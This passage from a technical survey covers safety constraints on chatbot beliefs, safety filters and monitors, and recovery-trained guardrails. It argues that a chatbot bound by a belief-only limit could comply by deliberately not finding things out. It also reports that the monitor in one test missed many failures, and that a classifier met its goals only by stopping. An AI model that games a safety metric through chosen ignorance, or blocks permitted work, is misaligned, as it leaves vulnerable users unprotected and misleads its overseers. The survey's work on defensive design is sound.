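All three definitions rely on the belief being right, and the belief is only as good as the model behind it. When the evidence supports several models, the designer can require the limit to hold under each one:

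max over θ in Θ of Σ b^θ(s) ≤ δ, again summing over the states s in F.

Θ is the set of candidate models. Each model θ has its own transition and observation probabilities, so each gives a different belief after the same conversation. In *Verification of Uncertain POMDPs Using Barrier Certificates*, Ahmadi, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2018) let each uncertain probability take any value in an interval and require safety for all those values. Their example is a Mars rover whose sensor accuracy is uncertain.

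In *Shielded Trajectory Sampling for Personalized Relational Safety in Conversational AI*, Picano and Niyato (2026) apply the idea to users who may become emotionally dependent on a chatbot. They accept a plan of future replies only if its probability of avoiding harm is at least 1 − δ under every candidate model.

The most pessimistic model can change from one message to the next, so using one model throughout may not always give the most pessimistic estimate. Suppose that, in a second model of the running example's detector, it flags only 50% of distressed users' messages instead of 80%. Starting from p = 0.05, the probability of distress after an unflagged message is 0.012 under the original model and 0.028 under the second. After a flagged message, the original model gives the higher probability, 0.30 compared with 0.21.

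The worst-case definition protects a user only if one of the candidate models describes that user well enough. Adding models makes this more likely, but each one can only shrink the safe set, which leads to more refusals.

### One turn or the whole conversation

A limit that looks strict for one turn can be loose for a conversation. If each of 30 replies carries a 1% risk of harm for a user who has so far been unharmed, the risk over the whole conversation is

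1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 26%.

A limit on the whole conversation has a different form:

Pr(no failure in turns 1 to N | b₀, π) ≥ 1 − δ,

where b₀ is the belief at the start and π is the policy. Santana, Thiébaux and Williams (2016), in *RAO*, derive the risk of violating a constraint during a run of a POMDP and search for the best policy that keeps this risk within a limit.

One can turn a limit on the probability of failure over a whole conversation into limits for single turns using Boole's inequality, which says that the probability of at least one failure is no more than the sum of the separate probabilities. Divided equally, a 1% limit over 30 turns allows about 0.033% per turn. This keeps the total risk within the limit even when the risks are related, but *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (2014) points out that giving every step the same share is needlessly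 conservative. In a conversation, most turns may need almost none of the allowance, while a few ambiguous ones need much more than a thirtieth.

In the running example, a policy can always meet a 1% limit on the risk of harm per turn, but no policy can meet a 1% limit for the whole conversation. A supportive reply never carries more than a 1% risk of harm on the next turn, and an ordinary reply stays within 1% as long as p is no higher than 0.10. Over 30 turns, however, a user who starts out steady has a 43% chance of coming to harm if every reply is ordinary, and a 1.6% chance if every reply is supportive.

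Repeating a check that covers only a few turns does not give the same guarantee over a longer period. Picano and Niyato's method checks eight turns ahead and repeats the calculation at every turn, but their simulated conversations last 30 turns. With a 5% tolerance and two-reply plans, 2.7% of conversations under their planner reached the harmful stage. Under a simpler rule, which chose the most helpful reply that passed the same eight-turn check, 6.3% did.

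A limit on the risk over a whole conversation can also hide how that risk is distributed. An overall risk of 1% could mean 1% in every conversation, or 20% in one conversation out of 20 and none in the rest. Zhitnikov and Indelman criticise chance constraints for this averaging over future observations. They instead apply the tolerance δ to each belief and use a second limit, ε, to cap the probability that any belief along the way violates that tolerance. For a chatbot, ε would be the largest acceptable share of conversations in which the belief leaves the safe set. In robot simulations, their algorithms were much faster than a chance-constrained baseline and avoided collisions equally well.

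### The ignorance problem

If a safety requirement limits only what a chatbot believes, the chatbot can comply by not finding things out. Operations researchers have debated a related puzzle since the 1970s, but the application to chatbots below is an original argument, not a published result.

If 50 of a chatbot's 1,000 users are minors, the chatbot starts with a 5% probability that any given user is a minor. Suppose the safe set requires this probability to stay below 10%. The chatbot could ask a question that is as accurate about age as the running example's detector is about distress. By the same arithmetic as before, the answers would flag 40 minors and 95 adults, and the probability for these 135 users would rise to 30%. Because some answers would move the belief outside the safe set, the chatbot can't ask the question under this requirement. A chatbot that never asks keeps its belief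 at 5% and complies, but it gives all 50 minors the replies it gives to adults.

Asking the question doesn't change any user's age, so the probability that a user is a minor, averaged over the possible answers, is still 5%. The answers only divide users into a group with a higher probability and a group with a lower one. Any question informative enough to protect minors is likely to push the higher-probability group over the limit.

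Ignorance helps most when the hidden state is uncommon and does not change. If 30% of users were minors, the chatbot would break the limit from the start and could comply only by learning more. The probability of distress can also rise without new evidence. If the chatbot in the running example ignored its detector and gave only ordinary replies, its estimated probability that an initially steady user was distressed would be 0.05, 0.09 and 0.12 after the first three replies, and would level off at 0.22. In robotics, uncertainty is often a disadvantage. In an example from Vahs and colleagues, a drone must have at least a 90% chance of being on the safe side of a wall, so the less certain it is of its position, the further away it has to stay.

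Blau (1974), in *Stochastic Programming and Decision Analysis*, gave an example in which a chance constraint gives information a negative value and makes perfect information worth less than a sample. *Blau's Dilemma Revisited* later used another numerical example to show how hard it is to explain the value of information in chance-constrained programming. *Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming* called the technique seriously deficient after comparing it with models that include *recourse* (corrective decisions made after some of the uncertainty has resolved).

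The law partly addresses deliberate ignorance through the doctrine of wilful blindness. *Operationalising Extended Cognition* (2025) explains that the doctrine applies to a firm that knows a fact is highly probable and takes deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. One sign of this is that the firm chose not to run an easy check. The doctrine would not obviously cover the chatbot above, because a 5% chance that a user is a minor is not a high probability.

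### Repairing the definition

A better requirement covers the belief and the reply together. A pair (b, a) is safe if

Σ b(s) · r(s, a) ≤ δ, summing over all states s,

where r(s, a) is the probability that reply a harms a user in state s. Believing that someone is probably a minor is then no violation. The violation would be to give that person an adult's reply. *Anytime Probabilistically Constrained Provably Convergent Online Belief Space Planning* (2024) includes a similar check for robots, limiting the belief after an action but before the next observation, although its purpose is to account for observations that the planner has not sampled.

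This change removes the penalty for asking, but the chatbot can still pass without asking. For example, suppose an ordinary reply has a 10% chance of harming a minor on each turn and never harms an adult, while a restricted reply harms nobody. One chatbot gives every user 30 ordinary replies. Another asks its question once, then gives restricted replies to the 135 users whose answers suggest they are minors and ordinary replies to the other 865.

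| Requirement | Never ask | Ask once and restrict |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the user is a minor stays below 10% | Met (5%) | Broken for 135 users (30%) |
| Each reply has at most a 1% risk of harm | Met (0.5%) | Met (0.1%) |
| At most 1% of users come to harm over 30 turns | Broken (4.8%) | Met (0.96%) |

Only the limit on actual outcomes over the whole conversation separates the two chatbots correctly. The chatbot that doesn't ask harms about 48 minors, and the one that asks harms about 10. Under this limit, a chatbot gains nothing by not asking, because the number of minors harmed depends on the replies they receive, whatever the chatbot believes about them.

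*On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017) recommends a similar change for machine learning. If an algorithm may choose any solution that appears safe, and it has many candidates, it is likely to find one that appears safe only by luck. The paper therefore requires the solution the algorithm returns to be safe with high probability.

A chatbot can satisfy a limit on outcomes without asking any questions. It could give restricted replies to all 1,000 users, which would harm nobody but would restrict 950 adults instead of 95. A designer could require the chatbot to seek information. *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability* (2026) does this for robots by giving the controller a separate objective of reducing its uncertainty. But a chatbot with such an objective might ask users their age before helping with a cake recipe. If the designer combines the outcome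 limit with an ordinary goal of being useful, the chatbot has a reason to ask only when the answer could change its reply.

It also matters whether the 1% limit applies to the average over all users or to every belief the chatbot might reach. The average risk is 0.96%, but the risk among the 865 users who receive ordinary replies is 1.1%, so this policy would fail the stricter requirement. The chatbot could fix that by asking another question, because it has a harmless reply to fall back on.

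If no harmless reply is available, reapplying the limit after every message brings back the ignorance problem. Suppose the running example's chatbot must keep the risk of harm over the next 30 turns below 3%. At p = 0.30, supportive replies keep this risk at 2.5%. If the user then says plainly that they are distressed, the risk rises to 4.6% and no policy can meet the limit, so by this standard the chatbot would have done better not to learn of the distress.

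A limit set once, at the start of the conversation, avoids this. The policy can always disregard an answer, so a free and harmless question cannot raise the lowest achievable risk. The same reasoning underlies a familiar principle, discussed in *When Ignorance is Bliss* (2014), that someone who represents uncertainty with a single probability distribution should never ignore free information. The same paper finds that ignoring information can be reasonable with a set of distributions, as in the worst-case definition. However, Iskandar (2026), in *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities*, shows that perfect information never has negative value under a worst-case rule, provided that the decision maker evaluates in advance a plan for responding to each possible outcome. A limit set at the start also has a drawback. It allows a higher risk for some users as long as others have a lower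 one, and the users at higher risk may be the ones who have just told the chatbot that they are in trouble.

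## Finding the beliefs from which safety can be kept

Once the designer has set a limit on risk, the next task is to find the viable set of beliefs, meaning the beliefs from which some way of replying keeps the risk within that limit from then on. This is difficult because the belief changes whenever a message arrives, and the chatbot controls its replies but not the user's messages.

### The largest safe set

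Bajcsy and Fisac define the largest set of this kind over the AI's internal states, written z. If F is the inferred failure set, then

Ω\* = {z₀ : some AI policy keeps zₜ outside F at every time t ≥ 0, whatever allowed policy the human follows}.

To find this set, Bajcsy and Fisac define a game in which a "virtual adversary" chooses the worst behaviour that the limits allow. Real users are not trying to get hurt, but assuming the worst case means the designer does not have to estimate how likely each kind of behaviour is.

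A *margin function* ℓ(z) provides the score. It is negative inside F, and elsewhere it measures the distance from failure. The value of a starting point is the lowest margin that will ever occur if both sides play as well as they can:

V(z₀) = max over AI policies, min over human policies, of the smallest ℓ(zₜ) at any time t ≥ 0.

Ω\* contains exactly the starting points where V is at least 0. For the car, the margin can be its distance to the queue, which starts at 60 metres. The best policy, full braking, needs 75 metres to stop the car, so V is −15 and the car is outside the safe set.

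Computing V directly from this definition would mean examining endless futures. The Isaacs equation, a standard tool for games of this kind, replaces them with a single round of play:

V(z) = max over a, min over u, of min{ ℓ(z), Eₒ[V(z′)] }.

Here a is the AI's reply, u is the user's next action, z′ is the internal state that results, and Eₒ is an average over the AI's other observations, o. V is the lower of the present margin and the expected value after one more round. Since V appears on both sides, a solver typically starts with a guess and applies the equation repeatedly until the values converge. A language model's internal state has far too many dimensions for an exact solution, so Bajcsy and Fisac suggest approximating the two players' policies with machine learning, for example through self-play. Their paper is a roadmap and does not compute V for a chatbot.

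### When a good average hides a bad outcome

The equation takes the worst case over the user's actions, including typed messages, and averages only over what the AI learns in other ways, such as from a sensor, a web search or an estimation algorithm. An average can be good even if some of the outcomes it includes are unacceptable.

The chatbot that must keep the probability of a user being a minor below 10% shows how this can happen. Suppose it starts at 5% and can run an automatic age check with the same error rates as the running example's detector. The margin is 0.10 − p, where p now stands for the probability that the user is a minor, so it starts at 0.05. In 13.5% of cases the check flags the user, p rises to 0.30 and the margin falls to −0.20. In the rest, p falls to 0.012 and the margin rises to 0.088. The average is

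0.135 × (−0.196) + 0.865 × 0.088 ≈ 0.05.

Nothing else changes the user's age or forces the chatbot to check again, so these margins are also the values of V. According to the equation, running the check is as safe as skipping it. But more than one in eight checks moves the belief out of the safe set, which violates the definition of Ω\*.

One advantage of the average is that it doesn't penalize the chatbot for finding out whether the user is a minor, so the ignorance problem disappears. But this works only because the average lets comfortable margins for probable adults offset violations for probable minors.

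To make the equation match the definition, a designer can replace the average over observations with a minimum. The chatbot must then be able to stay safe after every possible observation, however unlikely. Alternatively, the designer can keep the average but apply it to the probability of staying safe, since averaging that probability doesn't hide unsafe outcomes.

### The probability of staying safe for a fixed number of turns

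Lesser and Oishi (2014), in *Reachability for Partially Observable Discrete Time Stochastic Hybrid Systems*, take this second route. They look for the policy π that maximises

Pr(sₜ is in K for every t from 0 to N),

where K is the set of acceptable states and N is the number of steps. Their method is *dynamic programming*, which means solving the last step first and working backwards. At the end, the value is the probability that the final state is acceptable. At each earlier step, it is the highest value that any action can achieve, averaged over the observations that might follow. This average is legitimate because the overall chance of staying safe really is the weighted average of the chances after each possible observation.

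An ordinary belief is not always enough for this calculation, because it describes only the user's present condition. A user who came to harm on the fourth turn may have recovered by the tenth. Lesser and Oishi therefore track the probability that the user is in each state now and has never left K before. They show that this is equivalent to another team's method, which adds a yes-or-no record of past safety to the state. In the running example, harm is permanent, so the "harmed" state already records this and the ordinary belief is enough.

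Take two turns of the running example with δ = 0.01, starting with an unharmed user whose probability of distress is p. Suppose both replies are supportive. The first harms 1% of distressed users, which adds 0.01p to the risk. The share of users who are distressed after it is

0.02(1 − p) + 0.69p = 0.02 + 0.67p,

and the second reply harms 1% of these. The total risk is 0.0002 + 0.0167p, which is within 1% as long as p is no higher than 0.587.

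The same arithmetic gives the limits for other plans:

| First reply | Second reply | Risk of harm over two turns | Within 1% if p is at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supportive | Supportive | 0.0002 + 0.0167p | 0.587 |
| Supportive | Ordinary if the next message is unflagged, otherwise supportive | 0.0006 + 0.0288p | 0.328 |
| Supportive | Ordinary | 0.0020 + 0.0770p | 0.104 |
| Ordinary | Supportive | 0.0005 + 0.1075p | 0.088 |
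| Ordinary | Ordinary if the next message is unflagged, otherwise supportive | 0.0014 + 0.1210p | 0.071 |
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 0.0050 + 0.1750p | 0.029 |

The safe set for two turns therefore contains every belief up to p = 0.587. The chatbot can give an ordinary reply now only if p is at most 0.088. Above that, it must start with a supportive one. For example, after the flagged message that put p at 0.30, it must give a supportive reply, but it can return to an ordinary one if the next message is unflagged. Waiting for the detector before choosing the second reply roughly triples the range of beliefs from which a supportive reply followed by an ordinary one is acceptable, raising the upper limit from 0.104 to 0.328.

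Looking further ahead makes the safe set smaller. With a one-turn limit of 1%, a supportive reply was acceptable at any p. Over two turns, the cut-off for p is 0.587. From 20 turns onwards the set is empty, because even a user known to be steady faces a risk above 1% if every reply is supportive.

The number of plans also grows very fast with the number of turns. There are two plans for one turn, and eight for two turns (the table leaves out the two perverse ones that give an ordinary reply only after a flag). There are 128 plans for three turns, 32,768 for four and more than two billion for five. Many are worse than some other plan at every belief, but finding and discarding them takes time too.

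### Approximating from the safe side

The risk of each plan in the table is a straight line in p, so the highest achievable probability of safety is the upper edge of a set of straight lines. Lesser and Oishi (2014), in *Computational Techniques for Reachability Analysis*, prove that the same holds for their more general systems if there are finitely many possible actions and observations. This lets them use *point-based* methods from POMDP research, which keep only the best plan found for each belief in a sample and use those plans for the beliefs in between.

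The approximation keeps only plans that the controller could follow, so the computed probability of safety is never higher than the true maximum. If the model is right, any belief that passes the test is safe, though the test may reject some beliefs that should have passed.

How many beliefs the method wrongly rejects depends on how densely the sample covers the possible beliefs. Lesser and Oishi prove that the error is at most the number of steps multiplied by the largest gap between a belief and its nearest sampled neighbour. By this bound, computing the running example's 30-turn risk to within 0.1 percentage points would take about 30,000 evenly spaced values of p. A grid that fine is easy to compute when one number describes the belief, but infeasible when it takes 29, as it did for the 30 combinations of age, distress and dependence. The bound is a worst case, and the error may be much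 smaller with a well-chosen sample.

*Approximate Safety Verification and Control of Partially Observable Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (Lesser and Oishi, 2014) extends the method to continuous states and proves that the result approaches the true probability from below. The paper assumes linear dynamics and Gaussian (bell-curve) noise, and demonstrates the method on a temperature-control problem. Nothing suggests that a person's distress meets these assumptions, but the running example doesn't need them because it has only a handful of states.

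### Why a best guess about the user is not enough

Engineers often use an estimator to produce a best guess of the state and a separate controller that acts as if the guess were true. Lesser and Oishi warn that this division may not be optimal for staying in a safe set, and that treating the estimate as certain may overstate how safe the system is.

In the running example, the user is most probably steady when p = 0.30. A controller that treated this as certain would calculate a risk of 0.05% for an ordinary reply followed by a supportive one. The true risk is 3.3%, about 65 times as high, because nearly all the danger comes from the less probable state, which the controller ignores.

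Passing on the whole belief fixes this problem, but the estimator's design must still take the replies into account. A reply affects both how the user feels and what their next message will reveal, and a plan that waits for evidence depends on the quality of that evidence. If the detector missed more distressed users, the 0.328 in the table would fall, even though neither reply would be more dangerous.

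### Three flagged messages in a row

The guarantee lasts only two turns unless the chatbot renews it. To renew it every turn, the chatbot has to keep the belief at or below 0.587 permanently, so the question is whether the set of beliefs in that range, or some part of it, is invariant.

The beliefs from which safety can be kept can be found by elimination. The first round removes every belief from which the next message could push p above 0.587 even after a supportive reply. A flag does this from any p above 0.195, so only beliefs up to 0.195 remain. The second round removes those from which p could jump above 0.195, which leaves beliefs up to 0.014. The third round removes the rest of the safe set. This procedure is the game with the average replaced by a minimum.

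The failure can occur even when the user is certainly steady at the start, which is the most favourable case. With supportive replies throughout, three flagged messages in a row raise p from 0 to 0.14, then 0.51, then 0.82. At 0.82, even two supportive replies carry a 1.4% risk of harm. No other choice of replies would have helped, because an ordinary reply always leaves p higher than a supportive one, and a higher p at one step leads to a higher p at the next.

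Such a run has a probability of about 0.7% over the first three turns, or one conversation in 140, and no other sequence of that length takes the belief out of the set. But the detector flags 10% of steady users' messages, so such a run is always possible under the model. A chatbot in this position can therefore guarantee only that its belief will stay in the set with a specified high probability.

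A looser tolerance would allow a strict guarantee. Under supportive replies, an endless run of flags raises p only to about 0.94, because some distressed users recover each turn. The two-turn risk at that belief is 1.6%. If δ were slightly above 1.6%, every belief the chatbot could reach this way would be acceptable. The guarantee would be strict only because the designer had accepted that risk for a user who was almost certainly distressed.

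### Barrier functions and the next message

The calculations so far work backwards from the future. A barrier function gives a simpler check on one step at a time. The designer describes the safe set as the beliefs where h(b) is at least 0, and Ahmadi and colleagues, in their work on teams of robots, require that

h(b′) − h(b) ≥ −α(h(b)),

where b′ is the next belief. The function α increases from α(0) = 0 and is always smaller than its argument. If α(r) = 0.5r, for example, h may lose at most half of its present value in one step. It can halve as often as it likes without becoming negative, so a belief that starts inside the set stays inside. The belief may move quickly towards the edge while it is far away, but must slow down as it gets close. If it starts outside, the same condition drives it back towards the set.

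The paper states that a set is invariant if and only if such a function exists. The function's existence does guarantee invariance, which is what a safety argument needs. But the claim that every invariant set has such a function is too strong. A system could move in one step from well inside an invariant set exactly to its edge, which is harmless, but the condition on the function forbids it.

For dialogue, the bigger limitation is that the theorem concerns systems in which the present state determines the next one. The current belief determines the next belief only when the reply and the user's next message are both known. *Barrier Functions for Multiagent-POMDPs with DTL Specifications* (Ahmadi, Singletary and colleagues, 2020) accordingly defines the belief's dynamics for a given observation and action. The algorithm in the earlier paper takes an observation as input, computes the belief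 that would follow from each action, and picks the most rewarding action that passes the safety check. But a chatbot has to send its reply before it sees the next message.

In the running example at p = 0.30, with h = 0.587 − p and the halving rule, the next p may be at most 0.44. After a supportive reply, p falls to 0.06 if the next message is unflagged, which is well within the limit. There is a 26% chance that the message is flagged, in which case p rises to 0.69, outside the safe set. A check that assumed an unflagged message would miss this risk and approve the reply.

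In the robot paper's simulation, a drone and two ground vehicles had to retrieve a sample. Each action had to give the vehicle fetching the sample at least a 95% chance of entering passable terrain. The original route didn't meet this requirement, but a longer, corrected route did. Both routes reached the sample, so the simulation shows that the check can enforce the requirement, but not how many accidents it prevents.

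*Control Theory Meets POMDPs*, by Ahmadi and colleagues, gives a stricter test that covers every message. A *barrier certificate* is a function B of the time and the belief. It is negative for every permitted starting belief and positive for every unsafe belief at the chosen time, and it never increases from one turn to the next, whatever the system does or observes. If such a function exists, the belief cannot be unsafe at that time. Bayes' rule is a ratio of two linear expressions, so a computer can search for B among polynomials using sum-of-squares programming. The search may fail even when the system is safe.

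No search for a certificate can succeed when the system is not safe. In the running example, if the chatbot starts from p = 0 and always gives supportive replies, the belief cannot leave the set within two turns but can on the third, so no certificate exists for three turns. If the certificate must also allow for ordinary replies, none exists even for two turns, because p can reach 0.30 after the first turn and 0.76 after the second. The paper also gives a version for a fixed policy, which needs to consider only the action the policy would take at each belief. This version is more useful for a chatbot, since no designer would want to certify every reply it could give.

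### Leaving room for surprising evidence

Vahs and colleagues deal with the unknown observation directly. Their drones move continuously but receive measurements at separate moments. Between measurements, the belief changes predictably, and a barrier condition keeps it inside the safe set with certainty. When a measurement arrives, the belief jumps, and no controller can prevent a misleading measurement from moving it out of the safe set.

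In one example, a drone must be 99% sure of staying on the safe side of a wall. Its belief about its position has a variance of 0.3, and its sensor noise has a variance of 0.1. If the belief is at the edge of the safe set, the next measurement has a 9% chance of pushing it out. The drone may still be in a safe place when this happens. The barrier condition then brings the belief back into the set over time, but the drone could leave the safe side before that happens.

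The remedy is to shrink the safe set by a margin γ and keep the belief inside the smaller set. The designer chooses ε, the largest acceptable probability that a measurement will push the belief out of the original set, and a formula gives γ. The guarantee covers one measurement at a time and requires the belief to start inside the smaller set.

In 100 simulated runs past an obstacle, two rival methods each had three collisions. The belief barrier had one without the margin and none with it, when ε was 1%. These counts are too small to rank the methods with confidence. The margin raised the average time to reach the goal only slightly, from 4.10 to 4.16 seconds. One rival, which planned ahead, took 3.35 seconds.

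The certain part of this guarantee covers less in a conversation. A drone can make many control decisions between two position readings, but a chatbot normally gets a message after every reply, so each predictable step ends in a jump in its belief. The drone's belief is also a bell curve that shifts by small or large amounts, so the designer can lower the risk slightly by widening the margin slightly.

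In the running example, this trade is not gradual. With supportive replies and p at or below 0.195, no single message can take the belief above 0.587. Just above 0.195, a flag can, and the chance of a flag is 21%. A designer who would accept a 5% chance of leaving the set must therefore use the same cut-off as one who would accept none. A detector that gave a graded score instead of a flag would allow finer choices.

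### What a computer can decide

All these methods either fix the number of turns or use a condition that is sufficient but not necessary. There is a theoretical reason for this. *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning* (Madani, Hanks and Condon, 1999) proves that no algorithm can determine, for every planning problem, whether some plan has a probability of success above a chosen threshold. The proof adapts an older result about probabilistic finite automata, which are simple machines that change state at random as they read a string of symbols.

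A chatbot faces a question of this form if success means reaching the end of the conversation with the user unharmed, the required probability is 99%, and the conversation may be of any length. The problem is undecidable even without observations, according to *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011). Planning with observations includes planning without them as a special case, so it is undecidable too. The difficulty arises because nobody can say in advance how long a successful plan might have to be.

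The general problem is undecidable, but particular cases can still be easy. In the running example, we can tell without any computation that if the conversation never ended, the user would eventually come to harm under any policy. Fixing the number of turns also makes the problem decidable, because there are then finitely many plans, though checking them all may take too long. Ahmadi and colleagues note that the fixed-length problem for several agents who share all their observations is PSPACE-complete, and every known algorithm for such problems can take exponential time.

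The question also becomes decidable if the required probability of reaching a target is exactly 1. *Almost-sure reachability* is the problem of whether some policy achieves this. Some endless runs may still never reach the target, as Junges and colleagues point out, provided that all such runs together have probability zero. The problem is decidable because a solver needs only each belief's support (the states with nonzero probability), and there are finitely many supports.

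Although the problem is decidable, solving it can take a long time. *A Symbolic SAT-based Algorithm for Almost-sure Reachability with Small Strategies in POMDPs* (Chatterjee, Chmelík and Davies, 2015) reports that the general problem is EXPTIME-complete, so in the worst case the running time must grow exponentially. If the policy may react only to the latest observation, the problem is NP-complete, which is hard in theory, but good software exists for problems of this type. The paper's method translates the search for a policy into a large logical formula and uses a SAT solver to look for values that make the formula true. The method also covers policies with a small memory, which are often enough in practice. *Limit-sure reachability for small memory policies in POMDPs is NP-complete* (2024) addresses the related question of whether such policies can get arbitrarily close to probability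 1 without necessarily reaching it, and shows that deciding this is also NP-complete.

The strictest definition of a safe belief adds states to avoid and allows no chance of failure. The belief supports that satisfy it form a *winning region*. In *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding* (2023), a planner that stays within a suitable part of this region is guaranteed to meet the definition.

Junges and colleagues prove that if a support is winning, so is every support contained in it. Learning that some condition is impossible can therefore never take the system out of the winning region, whereas a flagged message can push a probability over its limit. A system that works with supports thus has no reason to avoid gathering information. In the running example, however, the winning region is empty because harm is always possible.

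## Keeping a conversation inside the safe set

Once we know which beliefs are safe, keeping a chatbot within them still requires checking each reply before the user sees it. Bajcsy and Fisac point out that a system whose only goal is to avoid failure might as well stay switched off. This is a drawback of the simplest method, which is to let the most cautious policy write every reply.

### The safety filter

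Bajcsy and Fisac propose leaving an ordinary chatbot in charge and overriding it only when its reply would remove the last way of staying safe. Their safety filter has three parts:

- The *fallback policy* tries only to avoid failure and ignores the user's task.
- The *monitor* takes a proposed reply and predicts whether the fallback could still keep the conversation safe after it.
- The *intervention scheme* sends the reply if it passes this check, and otherwise substitutes one that does, such as the fallback's own.

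Suppose the chatbot in the running example must keep the risk of harm over two turns at or below 1%, and its fallback is the supportive reply. The monitor then passes an ordinary reply only if p is at most 0.088, the limit calculated earlier for an ordinary reply followed by a supportive one. The filter therefore sends the ordinary reply unchanged at p = 0.05 and replaces it with the supportive reply at p = 0.30.

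By Theorem 1 in the same paper, such a filter keeps the AI's internal state out of the inferred failure set if the monitor classifies the starting state as safe under the fallback. This holds whatever the chatbot proposes and whatever the user does within the predicted limits. The filter sends a reply only if the fallback would still work afterwards, so the next turn always has at least one safe option, the fallback itself. Nobody has to analyse or retrain the chatbot that writes the ordinary replies.

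The guarantee depends on the monitor predicting correctly whether the fallback will succeed. It also depends on the conversation starting in a safe state, which it may not if the user is already in crisis. Finally, the user has to behave within the predicted bounds. Bajcsy and Fisac suggest that designers could set these bounds by having a language model generate many hypothetical reactions, but the guarantee would not cover a reaction outside them.

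Even then, the theorem protects only against failure as the AI assesses it. If a filter's estimator wrongly classifies a despairing user as steady, the filter can still satisfy the theorem throughout the conversation.

The theorem holds for any fallback, but a weak one can keep the system safe when starting from fewer states, so the filter has to intervene more often to keep the system within them. The least restrictive filter takes its fallback and monitor from the solution to the game in the previous section. That game's equation averages over some observations, so a monitor built on it could let through a reply that an unlucky observation then makes unsafe.

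The turn-by-turn argument also fails when the designer tolerates a small risk instead of none. In the running example, flagged messages can push p above 0.587, where the risk exceeds the 1% limit even with two supportive replies. No reply then passes the filter, including the fallback. The designer has to decide beforehand what the filter should do then. The obvious choice is to send the least risky reply, but the risk would still be above 1%.

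Bajcsy and Fisac expect that filters with learned parts will offer only statistical assurances for the foreseeable future. Such assurances allow very rare failures with severe consequences.

### Training a model to recover

Pandya, Bland and colleagues built and tested filters of this kind in *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025). They argue that most AI guardrails can only detect and block dangerous outputs, and that blocking is not always safe. For example, an AI driving a car can cause a crash if it refuses to steer towards a gap in the traffic.

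They fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, by reinforcement learning in simulators. The training signal was the distance from an actual failure, such as the amount left in a shopper's budget, rather than a judgement about whether the text looked dangerous. The model learned a value for each possible output, which estimates how close the system would come to failure if it gave that output and then did its best to recover. During training, a discount gives later steps less weight, which lets standard learning algorithms converge.

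The monitor checks whether these values are negative, which would mean that failure is coming even with the best recovery. The fallback selects the output with the highest value. When it has to produce whole sentences, the method blends the values with the original model's word probabilities to keep the text coherent.

The first test was a driving game. The model, called ReGuard, read a description of the car's position and the obstacles, then chose whether to steer left, steer right or go straight. For comparison, the researchers trained a "privileged" filter that had the exact positions as numbers, and a "myopic" policy that learned from another language model's judgement of each action. They also prompted general-purpose models to do the same job without further training. In this test, each system drove the whole way:

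| Driver | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Privileged filter | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Myopic policy | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

The general-purpose models are no longer the newest, and GPT-5 ran at its lowest reasoning setting, so ReGuard's lead may not stay this large. ReGuard's monitor was also seriously weak at detecting failures. It caught only 56% of the actions from which the fallback failed to recover, though it passed 99% of those from which the fallback could recover. It overestimated the fallback's ability to recover, so the theorem's condition of an accurate monitor did not hold.

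Pandya and colleagues then used the same guardrail, ReGuard, to protect three Llama models of different sizes as they drove. They compared it with Llama Guard, a safety classifier retrained for the task. ReGuard had the highest success rate with all three models. Llama Guard had the lowest failure rate, but only because its one response was to stop, which ended the simulation before the car could crash. It got no more cars to the goal than the unprotected models did. Adding a trained recovery policy helped little, because Llama Guard checked only whether the next action would cause a failure, and by the time it detected the danger, it was often too late to recover.

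A shopping test was less decisive. The agent had to bring a cart under a $50 budget by removing at most five items. ReGuard and GPT-4o each succeeded with seven of eight starting carts, while the small model without the safety training succeeded with five.

The last test is the closest to a conversation, because the AI could influence the car only by advising its driver, played by another language model. ReGuard gave advice when its monitor rated the driver's intended move as dangerous, which happened at 62% of steps. The share of safe arrivals rose from 44.9% to 64.2%. With a second simulated driver, which ignored any advice that did not sound urgent, safe arrivals rose from 26.4% to 41.6%, and 57.1% of runs still failed. In one example, the advice to this driver stressed the danger and put the instruction in capitals. ReGuard's prompt included the correct move, so the test measured how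 well it could persuade the driver, not whether it could work out what to do.

To train a similar filter for distress, a designer would need a simulator that reports whether a user came to harm. Pandya and colleagues say that even many tasks that AI agents perform lack reliable simulators. Their formulas also assume that the AI's internal state corresponds to a single state of the world, which is the best-guess approach that understated the risk about 65-fold in the running example. They mention a stricter version that requires every state compatible with the AI's information to be safe, but, like the strictest definition of a safe belief, it would rule out almost every user.

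### Rules enforced while the conversation runs

Ramnauth and colleagues have tried a looser form of enforcement with real people. In their Grounded Observer, a base model proposes a reply, and a separate observer scores both the reply and the conversation so far on features such as tone, length and empathy. Rules called *overlays* set limits on these scores. Designers can add or change overlays without retraining the base model. Some overlays forbid a type of reply, while others favour one type over another or encourage a reply under certain conditions.

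Each overlay has a *rigidity* setting, which determines how far a reply may fall short of a rule. Suppose a rule requires an empathy score of at least 0.50 when the user's estimated frustration is high, and this user's is 0.82, well above the threshold. A reply with an empathy score of 0.21 falls short by 0.29, and one with a score of 0.47 falls short by 0.03. If the overlay allows a shortfall of up to 0.05, the second reply can go out, and the observer may prompt the model to acknowledge the user's feelings more. If it allows only 0.01, the observer rejects both.

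When the observer rejects a reply, it sends the base model a description of what was wrong, and the model generates a new reply, up to a fixed number of times. If none is accepted, the observer can send a prewritten fallback. It can also reject a reply that passes every rule if confidence in the scores is too low.

The observer judges whether a reply is acceptable given the conversation so far, whereas the safety filter checks whether the chatbot could still recover afterwards. Ramnauth and colleagues describe a user who says that nobody would care if they disappeared. A reply that suggests getting some rest and thinking again tomorrow might pass every check on its tone and content, but simulating the next few turns might show that it often leads to the user expressing an immediate intention to act. The researchers propose this lookahead as an extension.

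The frustration score is also a single estimate of how frustrated the user is, whereas a belief would include how uncertain the system is. The researchers say the framework offers no absolute formal guarantee, both because of this uncertainty and because social norms are hard to turn into rules that software can check.

#### Small talk, autism therapy and a school

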